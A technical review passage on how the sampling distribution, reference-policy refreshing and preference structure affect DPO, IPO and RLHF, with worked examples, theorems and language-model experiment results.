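Xiao and colleagues suggest that the reward gap between the best and worst responses becomes so large that the loss saturates and the learning signal fades. But the DPO loss depends on the implicit reward gap, which starts at zero for every pair. In their training curves, best-against-worst pairs reached the lowest loss, but they did not produce the best policy. One plausible explanation is that the worst of 400 responses often has an obvious defect. The policy can easily learn to recognise the defect but gains little from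 doing so, because it seldom produces such responses.

In experiments by Feng and colleagues, pairing the best of only eight candidates with the worst gave a higher J than on-policy pairs. Moderately favouring uneven pairs may therefore help even where choosing the most extreme ones does not.

Xiao and colleagues recommend pairing the best of all the samples with the worst of five of them. As the total number of samples grew from 5 to 200, performance improved on all four models, apart from a slight drop on Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200. The method needs a reward score for every candidate, so it makes good use of cheap automatic labels but doesn't reduce the number of human labels needed.

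## When the sampler changes the policy that DPO converges to

When preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and the policy class contains π\*, DPO converges to π\* with any sampler that covers all the responses. If either assumption fails, the limit can depend on the sampler, and collecting more labels doesn't remove this dependence.

### Preferences that no reward can describe

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that one response beats another equal the difference between their rewards. For any three responses A, B and C, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A therefore sum to zero. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) prove the converse in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, showing that preferences fit the model if this sum is zero for every three responses. Cyclic preferences break this rule, and preferences with a clear ranking can break it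 too. A larger network can't fit preferences that break the rule, because it still gives each response a single score.

Suppose A is a short answer, B is a detailed one, and C is the same detailed answer with a mistake in it. A wins 60% of comparisons with either B or C, because 60% of people prefer short answers and the rest choose the detailed answer even when it contains the mistake. B beats C 95% of the time. These preferences contain no cycle, but the Bradley–Terry model can't fit them, because the win rates of A over B and B over C would require A to beat C 97% of the time.

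Let μ be the sampler, which draws both responses independently, and let h be the implicit reward gap. The DPO gradient is zero when every response's true average win rate against the sampler equals the one that the policy predicts:

Σ_y′ μ(y′) p(y, y′) = Σ_y′ μ(y′) σ(h(y, y′))

DPO therefore gets each response's average right, even if it can't get every pair right. With equal reference probabilities and β = 1, two samplers give these optima:

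| Sampler's probabilities for A, B and C | π(A) | π(B) | π(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.13 |

The uniform sampler often compares A and B with C, and B beats C far more convincingly than A does. To fit those results, DPO ranks B above A, although A wins when people compare the two directly. The other sampler mostly compares A with B, so DPO ranks A above B. Lowering β to 0.1 makes the two policies differ more, with B getting 90% of the probability under the uniform sampler and A getting 91% under the other. Both rows give the results with unlimited labels.

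*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves that the DPO optimum is the same for every sampler with full support only if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. If one policy is optimal for every such sampler, it is optimal for a sampler that puts nearly all its probability on two responses. By the condition above, the policy's prediction for that pair must then match the true preference probability. This holds for every pair, so the true preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model whose rewards are the policy's implicit rewards.

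RLHF has the same problem. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proved that whenever a Bradley–Terry reward model can't reproduce the preferences perfectly, the best-fitting one depends on the sampling distribution.

The loss in average utility can be large when people want different things. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures it as the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average that a method achieves. For RLHF and DPO, the worst-case ratio can grow exponentially with how sharply people's choices reflect their utilities, even when the two responses in a pair are drawn independently. If the responses are correlated, as they are when a team picks the best and worst of one batch, the ratio can be unbounded. For Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats, the ratio grows only linearly, however the pairs are sampled.

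### The closed form for IPO

For IPO, the squared-loss relative of DPO, the dependence on the sampler has a simple formula. Write u(y) for the implicit reward. The IPO loss on a labelled pair is proportional to

( u(y_w) − u(y_l) − 1/2 )²

so each label pulls the winner's implicit reward towards a lead of exactly one half. Labels that point in opposite directions partly cancel. Let q(y) be the true average win rate of y against the sampler, the left side of the condition above. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives u(y) = q(y) plus a constant, and the optimal policy is

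π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(q(y)/β)

This is the RLHF solution with the reward replaced by the win rate against the sampler. IPO therefore has a well-defined objective even when no reward exists. It maximises the average win rate against the sampler's responses, minus the usual KL penalty, so changing the sampler changes which responses the policy is trained to beat.

DPO and IPO rank responses in the same order by implicit reward and differ only in the size of the gaps between rewards. The win rate DPO predicts for a response rises with its implicit reward and equals q(y) at the optimum, so a higher q(y) always means a higher implicit reward. When the sampler is uniform, the ranking matches the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by its total wins in pairwise comparisons. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski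 and Maura-Rivero, 2026) uses this connection to study DPO as a voting method.

The formula also makes cyclic preferences easy to analyse. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time. Under uniform sampling, every response has an average win rate of one half, so the policy stays at the reference policy. If the sampler draws A half the time and the others a quarter each, C's win rate rises to 0.575 and B's falls to 0.425. The policy now favours C, but only because C usually beats A, which the sampler draws most often.

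### Which response comes first

A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response more than half the time. In the example with the short and detailed answers, A is the Condorcet winner, but it comes second under uniform sampling. It comes first only if the sampler draws C less than 22% of the time.

No fixed sampler avoids this for all preferences. For any sampler with full support, *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* constructs an example with three responses in which IPO doesn't rank the Condorcet winner first. The winner narrowly beats both of the others, while the second response beats the third by a wide margin. If the sampler draws the third response only 1% of the time, and the winner beats both others by the same margin, IPO fails to rank it first only when the winner gets less than about 50.5% of the votes against each. At least in examples of this kind, a sampler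 that rarely draws poor responses can therefore fail only when the top two are almost tied.

A sampler chosen for the particular preferences can always rank the Condorcet winner first. If it samples the winner almost every time, the winner is mostly compared with itself and has a win rate of about one half, while every other response has a win rate below one half. The paper extends this result to preferences without a Condorcet winner by using the Smith set, the smallest group of responses whose members all beat every response outside it. Some sampler concentrated on this set gives each member a win rate of at least about one half and ranks them all above the other responses.

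These are existence results. Someone who already knew the Condorcet winner would have little need to train on comparisons to find it. The paper suggests first estimating the preferences from early comparisons, but doesn't develop a procedure for doing so.

Getting the complete order right is harder, even when preferences contain no cycle. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, D, with the following win rates:

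| | against C | against D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% |
| B | 95% | 65% |

Among four responses, A beats B 51% of the time and C beats D 51% of the time. DPO ranks A above B only if the sampler mostly draws A and B, because B does better than A against C and D. It ranks C above D only if the sampler mostly draws C and D, because D does better than C against A and B. No sampler can meet both conditions, so DPO cannot learn both rankings.

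None of this can happen if preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that a better response does at least as well as a worse one against every opponent. The example violates this condition because the second-best response does much better than the best one against C. When the condition holds, IPO preserves the order under any sampler, and by the argument above so does DPO. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies the condition, as do many others.

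### Better opponents make the policy more extreme

Even when the sampler doesn't change how IPO ranks the responses, it affects how strongly IPO favours the best ones. Suppose two good responses have rewards 1 and 0, many poor ones have reward −4, and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Comparisons between the two good responses distinguish them, but comparisons with the poor ones barely do, because both good responses beat the poor ones at least 98% of the time.

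Suppose the sampler draws poor responses 90% of the time and splits the rest evenly between two good responses. The average win rates of the good responses then differ by 0.033. With β = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, IPO makes the better one 1.4 times as probable as the other. If the sampler draws poor responses 10% of the time, the difference is 0.209 and IPO makes the better one 8 times as probable as the other.

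*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves a general version of this result for strongly transitive preferences. Shifting the sampler towards higher-ranked responses widens the gap between two responses if the better one's advantage is concentrated in comparisons with high-ranked responses. This condition holds when there is a small group of good responses that differ enough from each other and a long tail of much worse ones, which is a fair description of a language model's output space.

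A wider gap helps in finding the best response but makes it harder to keep the answers varied. On-policy sampling makes this shift automatically as the policy improves, so its effects can build up over many rounds.

The result is weaker for DPO. In the example above, the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, so the sampler can't change the optimum, and DPO makes the better response about 22,000 times as probable under either sampler. When preferences don't follow that model, shifting the sampler slightly towards uniform sampling, or towards the lowest-ranked response, reduces a weighted sum of the gaps. The proof covers only small shifts and ignores a term that is small when the gaps are large.

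### When the policy class is too small

Preferences can follow the Bradley–Terry model perfectly and still leave DPO without a policy that fits them. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so its implicit rewards can't take every shape. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO then minimises

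Σ w(y, y′) KL( p(y, y′) ‖ σ(h(y, y′)) )

over the implicit rewards that the policy class can express. Here w is the probability of sampling the pair, and the KL divergence compares the true and predicted chances of winning. If some policy makes every term zero, the weights don't matter. Otherwise they determine which errors DPO tolerates.

The paper's example has three responses with rewards 3, 2 and 1 and equal reference probabilities. The policy has a single parameter θ, which multiplies the middle response's probability by e^θ, divides the best response's by the same factor and leaves the worst response's unchanged, before normalisation. We want θ to be negative, because that favours the best response. But a comparison between the middle and worst responses pushes θ up, because the middle response should win and raising θ is the only way to increase its probability relative to the worst.

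Now suppose a sampler draws the best response 3% of the time and each of the other two 48.5% of the time. About 89% of the pairs of different responses then compare the middle response with the worst. With β = 1, the results are as follows.

| Policy | Best | Middle | Worst | Average reward | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 | 2.000 |
| DPO, best response rarely sampled | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 1.87 | 1.770 |
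| DPO, uniform sampling | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 2.17 | 2.109 |
| DPO, on-policy sampling | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 2.36 | 2.152 |
| Highest J in this policy class | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 2.42 | 2.154 |

With unlimited, correctly labelled data, DPO can make the best response less likely and leave the policy worse than before training. RLHF with an accurate reward model would reach the result in the last row.

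Gopalan and colleagues also use the example to argue that global coverage isn't sufficient for DPO to reach the optimum. The reference policy gives every response a probability of one third, so global coverage, as Song and colleagues define it, is excellent. The example doesn't contradict Song and colleagues' bound, because the bound also depends on the error in the implicit rewards, which can't be small when no policy in the class fits the rewards.

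Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable correction to each response's implicit reward. It allows only corrections that wouldn't change the RLHF solution, at least when β is large and the policy stays near the reference policy. The corrected rewards can then fit every pair, so the pair frequencies no longer affect the result. In the example, AuxDPO can add 1.5 to both the best and the middle response, which leaves θ to fit the gap between them. This gives θ = −0.5/β under any sampler that covers all the pairs. With β = 1, J is 2.121, which is still below the best possible value because the approximation behind the method needs a larger β.

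Llama-3.1-8B scored 25.4% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge across many subjects, before training on the UltraFeedback preference dataset. After training, it scored 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. These runs didn't vary the pair frequencies, so they don't show whether AuxDPO's gain came from removing the dependence on those frequencies.

### When online DPO beats RLHF

On-policy sampling comes close to the best policy in the table because it concentrates on the responses the policy produces. Shi, Song and colleagues ask when this makes online DPO better than RLHF, given unlimited data and perfect optimisation. They measure performance by J, and in their version of RLHF they train the reward model on pairs drawn from the reference policy.

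| | Reward model can fit | Reward model can't fit |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy class contains π\*** | RLHF and DPO both reach π\* | DPO reaches π\*, RLHF may not |
| **Policy class lacks π\*** | RLHF finds the best policy in the class, DPO may not | Either can be better |

In the bottom-right case, the most interesting one for samplers, the reward model can express exactly the same rewards as the policy's implicit rewards, and neither can express the true ones. RLHF and offline DPO then end at the same policy, and Shi, Song and colleagues prove that online DPO can beat both. In the one-parameter example, if the reward model has the same limitation as the policy and learns from uniform pairs, RLHF and offline DPO both reach a J of 2.109, while on-policy DPO reaches 2.152. RLHF does worse because the reward model uses some of its limited capacity to fit comparisons that no longer matter to the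 improved policy. Retraining it on fresh pairs would probably remove much of this disadvantage, so the result is stronger evidence for fresh labels than for DPO.

In the bottom-left case, better sampling isn't always enough for DPO to match RLHF. Shi, Song and colleagues construct a problem in which online DPO does no better than offline DPO, even with the PILAF sampler, and RLHF beats both. Gopalan and colleagues note that the construction uses a special, symmetric reward for which DPO never moves from the reference policy. The example proves that a gap between online DPO and RLHF can exist, but gives little indication of how often it occurs.

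A weak policy class may be the more common problem, because the optimal policy is usually a more complicated function to learn than a reward model. A reward model only has to score a finished response, while the optimal policy has to choose each token according to the rewards of all the ways the response might continue, weighted by how likely the reference policy is to produce them.

Shi, Song and colleagues tested the theory in small experiments with GPT-2 Large and three random seeds, and the ranking of RLHF and online DPO changed as predicted. RLHF did better when they froze the first half of the policy's layers and gave RLHF the true reward model. Online DPO did better when they trained the whole policy but only the last block and output layer of the reward model.

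### What a convergence guarantee is worth

When the preferences define no reward, π\* does not exist, so a guarantee of fast convergence to it loses much of its meaning. In the example with the short and detailed answers, the mixed sampler DPO-Mix-P, which is meant to speed up training and converges quadratically under the Bradley–Terry model, changes the policy that DPO converges to. It gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.54 and 0.11 for A, B and C, while uniform sampling gives 0.39, 0.49 and 0.13.

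DPO-Mix-P also loses its quadratic convergence. Near its limit, each step leaves up to 32% of the error, compared with 31% for uniform sampling near its own limit. Quadratic convergence depends on the errors in every pair vanishing together at the optimum, but here some errors remain, and the sampler's weights keep changing the balance between them.

How much the sampler matters depends on how badly the model fits. Wills and colleagues bound the extra loss by two terms, one that a larger network can reduce and one that depends only on the preferences. To calculate the second term, they sum the log-odds around a cycle of three responses drawn from the sampler, square the sum, and average over such draws. If this average is small, a Bradley–Terry model fits the typical comparison well, though it may still get rare ones badly wrong.

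When the fit is poor, the choice of sampler partly determines the objective. IPO's formula suggests testing a sampler by whether its responses are a useful standard for the final policy to beat. A uniform sampler fails this test for language models, and so does an old dataset if its responses are much worse than the current policy's. On-policy sampling does better, but the responses to beat then change whenever the policy does.

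## Repeated rounds: stability when the model generates its own training data

In iterative DPO, each round's policy generates the responses for the next round, and in some implementations it also becomes the next reference policy. Sampling from the new policy changes which responses the labeller compares. If the new policy also becomes the reference, the KL penalty then measures distance from it instead of from the old reference. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and every round finds its optimum, the target policy changes only when the reference does.

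### A refreshed reference compounds the reward

Let π_k be the policy after round k. If the next round uses π_k as its reference, its optimum is

π_(k+1)(y) ∝ π_k(y) exp(r(y)/β)

If each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference, the policy after K rounds is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(K r(y)/β), where π_ref is the original reference. With a fixed reference, every round has the same target π\*.

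The compounding happens because a new reference resets all the implicit rewards to zero. In the three-response example with β = 1, the policy after one round has the correct implicit reward gap of 2 between C and A. That gap is zero when measured from the new reference. The labeller still prefers C over A in 88% of comparisons, so the second round adds another gap of 2.

| Refreshed rounds | π(A) | π(B) | π(C) | Average reward | J |
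|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 1.85 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.98 | −0.20 |

J uses the original reference throughout. The second round loses nearly all of the first round's gain in J, and the third leaves the policy worse than the reference. The average reward rises the whole time, so a team that tracks only reward won't notice the decline in J.

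A team can refresh the reference and still reach the original target by strengthening the penalty. When round k uses a penalty β_k, the exponents add up to r(y) Σ 1/β_k, so K rounds at Kβ end at π\*. This schedule also averages out label noise. If noise in round k shifts the learned reward by e_k, the final policy reflects the mean of these errors, whereas a fixed reference with a fresh fit each round keeps only the last one. At constant β, the errors add up instead, and a labeller's consistent bias compounds exactly as the true reward does. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes how using a policy distorted by noisy preferences as the next reference carries the distortion into the next objective.

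### Two ways to keep the original target

Kim and colleagues found this compounding in REBEL, an algorithm that learns from a reward model's scores instead of from wins and losses. In each round, REBEL samples pairs from the current policy π_k and minimises the average of

( β log(π(y)/π_k(y)) − β log(π(y′)/π_k(y′)) − [r(y) − r(y′)] )²

They propose two repairs. *Fixed regularisation* replaces π_k in the loss with the original π_ref. *Reward calibration* keeps π_k but subtracts what the policy has already learned from the reward:

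r_k(y) = r(y) − c log(π_k(y)/π_ref(y))

With c = β and an exact fit, the two repairs give the same policy. For other values of c, substituting r_k into the update gives

log(π_(k+1)(y)/π_ref(y)) = (1 − c/β) log(π_k(y)/π_ref(y)) + r(y)/β + constant

If c is between 0 and 2β, this converges to r(y)/c, so the calibration level c becomes the effective penalty. Setting c to zero recovers REBEL, which never converges.

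Kim and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for five rounds with REBEL and with the calibrated version. The starting model had a length-controlled win rate of 31.97% on AlpacaEval 2.

| Round | REBEL | With reward calibration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.84% | 39.02% |
| 2 | 43.02% | 42.16% |
| 3 | 43.81% | 42.67% |
| 4 | 43.63% | 43.90% |
| 5 | 42.90% | 44.07% |

REBEL peaks in round 3 and then loses 0.9 points, while the calibrated version keeps improving. Their best scores differ by only 0.26 points, and the results don't include the spread across runs.

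The compounding formula is also a poor explanation for the decline. The REBEL runs used β = 0.000001, 0.0001 and 0.01 in the first three rounds, and 0.01 after that. With exact fits, the first round alone would have multiplied the reward by a million, and rounds 4 and 5 would have increased the total multiplier by only 0.02%. The real runs must have stopped far short of each round's optimum. Even a policy that has collapsed onto the highest-reward response should score well if the reward model is right, so a falling win rate suggests that the policy had begun to exploit the reward model's errors.

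They tested fixed regularisation with a related method that turns reward differences into preference probabilities. The method's win rate rose from 37.89% to 43.99% over three rounds. REBEL also improved for three rounds, so this run was too short to show whether fixed regularisation prevents a later decline.

### When the highest reward is the goal

What Kim and colleagues call degeneration can also count as success. Kim, Bai and colleagues study a model in which the prompt x is a vector, the response y is a number, and the reward is −(w\*·x − y)². The policy draws y from a normal distribution with mean w·x and variance σ². They prove that if every round refreshes the reference and finds its optimum, then after t rounds

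w_t − w\* = β/(β + 2tσ₀²) · (w_0 − w\*) and σ_t² = βσ₀²/(β + 2tσ₀²)

where w_0 and σ₀² describe the starting policy. With β = σ₀² = 1, a third of the original error remains after one round, a fifth after two and about 5% after ten. The policy converges to the single best answer, and its variance goes to zero. A fixed reference would leave a third of the error in place forever, because that is where the penalty balances the reward. The error falls roughly as 1/t, which is slower than linear convergence.

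The theorem holds for any sampler that can produce every response, so it says nothing about which sampler is better. For that, Kim, Bai and colleagues compare two ordinary draws with a best-of-K sampler, which takes the best of K draws as one response and a single separate draw as the other. They compute the Fisher information about w at the start of a round, when all implicit gaps are zero. Relative to ordinary sampling, best-of-K multiplies it by

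(1 + η)/2

where η is the mean squared distance of the selected response from the policy's mean, in units of σ². When the target is far away, the best draw lies well out towards it and η is large. With K = 8 and a very distant target, the information is about 1.7 times as high. Near the target, the best draw lies close to the mean, η is at most about 0.5, and best-of-K gives no more than three quarters of the information of ordinary sampling. This suggests using best-of-K early and dropping it later.

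They also tried two rounds with an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, replacing the preferred responses in a dataset with the best of several samples. The policy beat ordinary DPO on the original data in 52.7% of comparisons after the first round and 58.6% after the second. The second round had better responses, a new starting point and more training, so the gain can't be attributed to any one of them.

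Developers give practical reasons for refreshing the reference. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) points out that if a fixed reference gives a preferred response almost no probability, any policy that makes that response reasonably likely has a huge implicit reward gap, and the loss flattens. In *video-SALMONN 2* (2025), a video and audio model, a round of DPO stopped improving after about 1,000 steps, and periodic refreshes let training continue. The training pairs came from the reference model, so each refresh also updated the sampler, and either change could explain the benefit.

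Under the Bradley–Terry model, refreshing the reference at constant β has the same target as a single round with a weaker penalty. It may still be easier to optimise, since it can replace one long move with many short ones. But a weaker penalty also gives the model more room to exploit a flawed reward. An ablation in *RiboPO* (2025), which designs RNA sequences, seems to show this. Refreshing the reference lowered the predicted folding energy, a proxy for stability, from about −35 to −48 kcal/mol. But a score for how well the molecule matched its intended structure fell to 0.16, compared with 0.24 and 0.29 in two multi-round runs without the refresh.

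### Refreshing part of the way

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* treats both choices as matters of degree. In round t, the reference policy is proportional to

π_t(y)^α π_ref(y)^(1−α)

and the sampler is

μ_t = λπ_t + (1 − λ)π_0

where π_0 is a fixed source of responses, such as an older model. The reference is fixed when α = 0 and fully refreshed when α = 1. The sampler is entirely on-policy when λ = 1. A full fit then gives

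π_(t+1)(y) ∝ π_t(y)^α π_ref(y)^(1−α) exp(u_t(y)/β)

where u_t is the implicit reward learned in that round. For IPO, it is the response's average win rate against μ_t. For DPO, it is the reward whose predicted average win rates match the true ones.

When preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, DPO learns u_t = r in every round, whatever the value of λ. For α below 1, the policy then converges to one proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/((1−α)β)). Setting α = 0.9 therefore has the same long-run effect as dividing the penalty β by ten.

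*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes TR-DPO, which updates the reference as a moving average by periodically moving it a fraction α of the way towards the current policy. Nothing pulls the reference back to the original. If the average is taken over log-probabilities and training finds the optimum between refreshes, each refresh adds αr(y)/β to the reference's log-probabilities. The reward term therefore keeps accumulating, but more slowly than if each refresh replaced the reference with the current policy.

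### Chasing a cycle

With cyclic preferences, refreshing the sampler can cause instability even when the reference is fixed. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 1/2 + m, and both π_ref and π_0 are uniform. As in the earlier example of a cycle, the uniform policy then reproduces itself. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* works out what happens to a small deviation from it. Each round rotates the deviation and multiplies its size by

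- √(α² + m²λ²/(3β²)) for IPO
- √(α² + 16m²λ²/(3β²)) for DPO

If this factor exceeds 1, the policy spirals away from the uniform one. The 16 appears because, near a win rate of one half, DPO's implicit reward changes four times as fast as the win rate. DPO with a penalty of 4β is therefore about as stable as IPO with a penalty of β. If α = 1, any nonzero on-policy share makes the uniform policy unstable.

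To see the spiral, take IPO with a fixed reference, fully on-policy sampling, β = 0.1 and 80% win rates. The factor is 1.73. Starting with slightly too much of A gives:

| Round | π(A) | π(B) | π(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.14 |

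By round 4 the policy mostly produces A, so the next round trains it to beat A, and it switches to C. The round after that trains it to beat C, and it switches to B. The sequence of policies does not converge, even though each round solves its optimisation problem exactly.

DPO becomes unstable more easily at the same penalty. With β = 0.1, a fixed reference and fully on-policy samples, the uniform policy is already unstable when each response beats the next about 54% of the time.

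Mixing in fixed data restores stability. For IPO, the paper proves that the policy converges to a single limit from every starting point if

α + (λ/(2β)) ‖P − 1/2‖ < 1

where P is the table of win rates and the norm is the largest factor by which P − 1/2 can stretch a vector. In the example, this guarantees convergence for λ below 0.38, while the uniform policy is unstable for λ above 0.58. With λ = 0.25, the same start comes within about 1 percentage point of the uniform policy in two rounds.

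The corresponding guarantee for DPO is much weaker:

α + λ/(β μ_min² s) < 1

Here μ_min is (1 − λ) times the smallest probability under π_0, and s is the slope of the logistic function at the largest implicit gap. For the same three responses with λ = 0.25 and a fixed reference, the theorem requires β > 16, although the local calculation puts the threshold for instability at 0.17. With a language model, the smallest response probability is so close to zero that the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

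### Collapse when there is a clear ranking

Strongly transitive preferences contain no cycles for the policy to follow, but the policy can still collapse onto one response. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves for both IPO and DPO that a fully refreshed reference (α = 1) makes the policy converge to the top response, provided that the ranking has no ties. When α is below 1, the other responses always keep some probability, but it can be tiny. For IPO, the better of two responses eventually gains a log-probability advantage of at least its smallest lead in win rate divided by (1 − α)β.

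The update doesn't support the paper's claim that on-policy sampling is among the causes of collapse, although the published bound for IPO also contains a factor of λ. With α = 1 and λ = 0, the sampler never changes, yet the same leads in win rate still accumulate every round. The paper's DPO simulations are also evidence against the claim, since a larger on-policy share slightly raised the policy's final entropy, a measure of its variety.

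These simulations used tables of preferences among four responses, without training a language model. The team built the tables from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored responses on five qualities such as correctness and verbosity. For each pair of responses, they picked one quality at random and turned the difference in scores into a win rate. Comparing different pairs on different qualities makes cycles more likely, but only 118 of the 7,497 tables contained one, and 4,924 were strongly transitive.

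On the cyclic tables, both IPO and DPO oscillated more when β was lower or λ was higher. Raising α also made IPO oscillate more but had little effect on DPO. On the transitive tables, DPO's policy became more concentrated mainly when β was lower, and to a lesser degree when α was higher. The main patterns held when the team estimated each win rate from five noisy comparisons, although DPO sometimes behaved very differently from one noisy table to the next. Each table stayed fixed for the whole run, so these tests don't include the fresh label noise that occurs in real training.

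### Amplified traits in language models

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) ran a similar loop with a real language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They first trained it to show a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone. In each later cycle, the preferred responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model. They compared two versions of the loop. One started each cycle from the latest model and used it as the reference, and the other used the initial model for both.

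The traits reliably grew stronger when training continued from the latest model, in some runs until they reached an extreme, but mostly did not when each cycle restarted. The one exception combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, where the growth stopped after the second cycle.

This is the result expected from compounding, but the experiment changed the starting weights and the reference together, so it can't show which mattered. The labels were also artificial, because the newer model's response always won. A judge with stable tastes might stop rewarding a trait once it became excessive. The outputs at first became more varied as the trait grew, and variety dropped only in runs where the text became badly incoherent. A policy can therefore drift a long way from its starting point before a fall in entropy reveals the drift.

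## Language-model experiments with fresh, stale and offline responses

In experiments, training on fresh responses usually works better than training on a fixed dataset, but few studies change only the sampler. A new source of responses often comes with more labels, better answers or a different reference policy, any of which can affect the result.

Three studies from 2024 found advantages to training on responses sampled from the current policy. Guo and colleagues found that people preferred the outputs of policies trained online to those of policies trained with the same methods on fixed data. Tajwar and colleagues compared many training methods in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* and found that on-policy sampling generally helped, as did losses that push down the probability of rejected responses. In *Understanding the Performance Gap between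 Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms*, Tang and colleagues found that neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data could explain the gap by itself, and that a different type of loss or a larger policy didn't close it. Their offline policies were better than the online ones at picking the winner of a pair but worse at writing good responses.

### Fresh pairs against a fixed batch

Kim and colleagues tested their coverage theory on summaries of Reddit posts. In each of five rounds, Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, wrote two summaries per post. A larger reward model picked the better one, and Pythia trained on the resulting pairs with β = 0.1. For comparison, an offline policy trained for five epochs on the pairs from the first round. GPT-5 mini compared both policies' summaries with the starting model's. Averaged over five runs, the on-policy version gained much more in win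 rate and reward. The offline version levelled off early and got worse after its first epoch.

Both versions had the same starting model, labeller and first batch, but the on-policy version received five times as many labelled pairs, so some of its advantage may come from the extra labels rather than the improved sampler. A third run that drew all five batches from the starting model would separate the two effects, and automatic labels would keep the labelling cost low.

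The chat experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, prompts from UltraFeedback and β = 0.05, with the reward model ArmoRM as the labeller. AlpacaEval 2 compared the policies' answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. ARC tests science knowledge, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

| Policy | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | ARC | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.97% | 31.37% | 62.54 | 52.46 |
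| Offline DPO, 3 epochs | 41.26% | 41.18% | 65.61 | 57.16 |
| On-policy DPO, round 1 | 39.83% | 37.64% | 63.48 | 53.62 |
| On-policy DPO, round 2 | 43.16% | 40.99% | 64.16 | 54.87 |
| On-policy DPO, round 3 | 45.44% | 43.54% | 64.51 | 55.54 |

After three rounds, on-policy DPO led offline DPO by 4.2 points on the length-controlled measure and 2.4 on the raw one. Offline DPO did better on ARC and TruthfulQA. The main description of the experiment doesn't specify which model wrote the offline pairs, so they may also differ in quality from the on-policy pairs.

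Fresh responses also helped the method that trains on preference probabilities, described in the previous section. Its length-controlled win rate was 36.45% with offline training and 43.99% after three on-policy rounds.

These results support the prediction that on-policy data become more useful over several rounds, but they don't test the predicted rate. If the win rate converged linearly, each gain would be a constant fraction of the one before. The gains were 7.9, 3.3 and 2.3 points, so the second was 42% of the first and the third was 68% of the second. Three rounds are too few to show whether convergence is linear, and the win rate doesn't measure distance from π\*.

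The predictions about label counts remain untested. Kim and colleagues didn't vary the batch size, so their experiments don't show whether poor coverage requires a large first batch or whether smaller batches in the middle of training would reduce the number of labels needed. A direct test would compare fixed and on-policy data with the same number of labels, and repeat the comparison for several label counts.

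### How often to refresh the sampler

A sampler becomes stale when the policy keeps training but the model that generates responses stays the same. Lanchantin and colleagues varied the number of policy updates between sampler refreshes while training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with checkable answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three tests.

| Sampler refreshed | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
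|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Never (offline) | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Every update | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |

Refreshing every 100 updates worked about as well as refreshing at every update. The standard errors on Math500 are 1.1 to 1.6 points, but they measure variation among sampled answers, not between training runs.

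The gap between offline and online training is harder to interpret, because the offline run kept the original reference policy while the other runs refreshed the reference along with the sampler. With a refresh at every update, the reference always equals the current policy. Every implicit reward gap is then zero when training computes the gradient, so the gradient for a pair is

−(β/2) ( ∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l) )

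Here β only scales the step, and nothing pulls the policy back towards its starting point. This training resembles an ordinary policy-gradient method, which may explain why online DPO scored about the same as GRPO, which reached 58.1% on Math500. GRPO is a policy-gradient method that compares each response's reward with the average for its prompt.

In this task, online DPO with a fixed reference could collapse into very short answers, and its validation reward fell. Short answers were more likely to be correct at the start of training, but in the unstable run they became too short.

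Sampling fresh responses also changes which problems the policy learns from, because training skips problems that the model always or never solves. As the policy improves, easy problems stop yielding preference pairs and some hard ones start to. Offline training keeps using the problems selected for the starting model.

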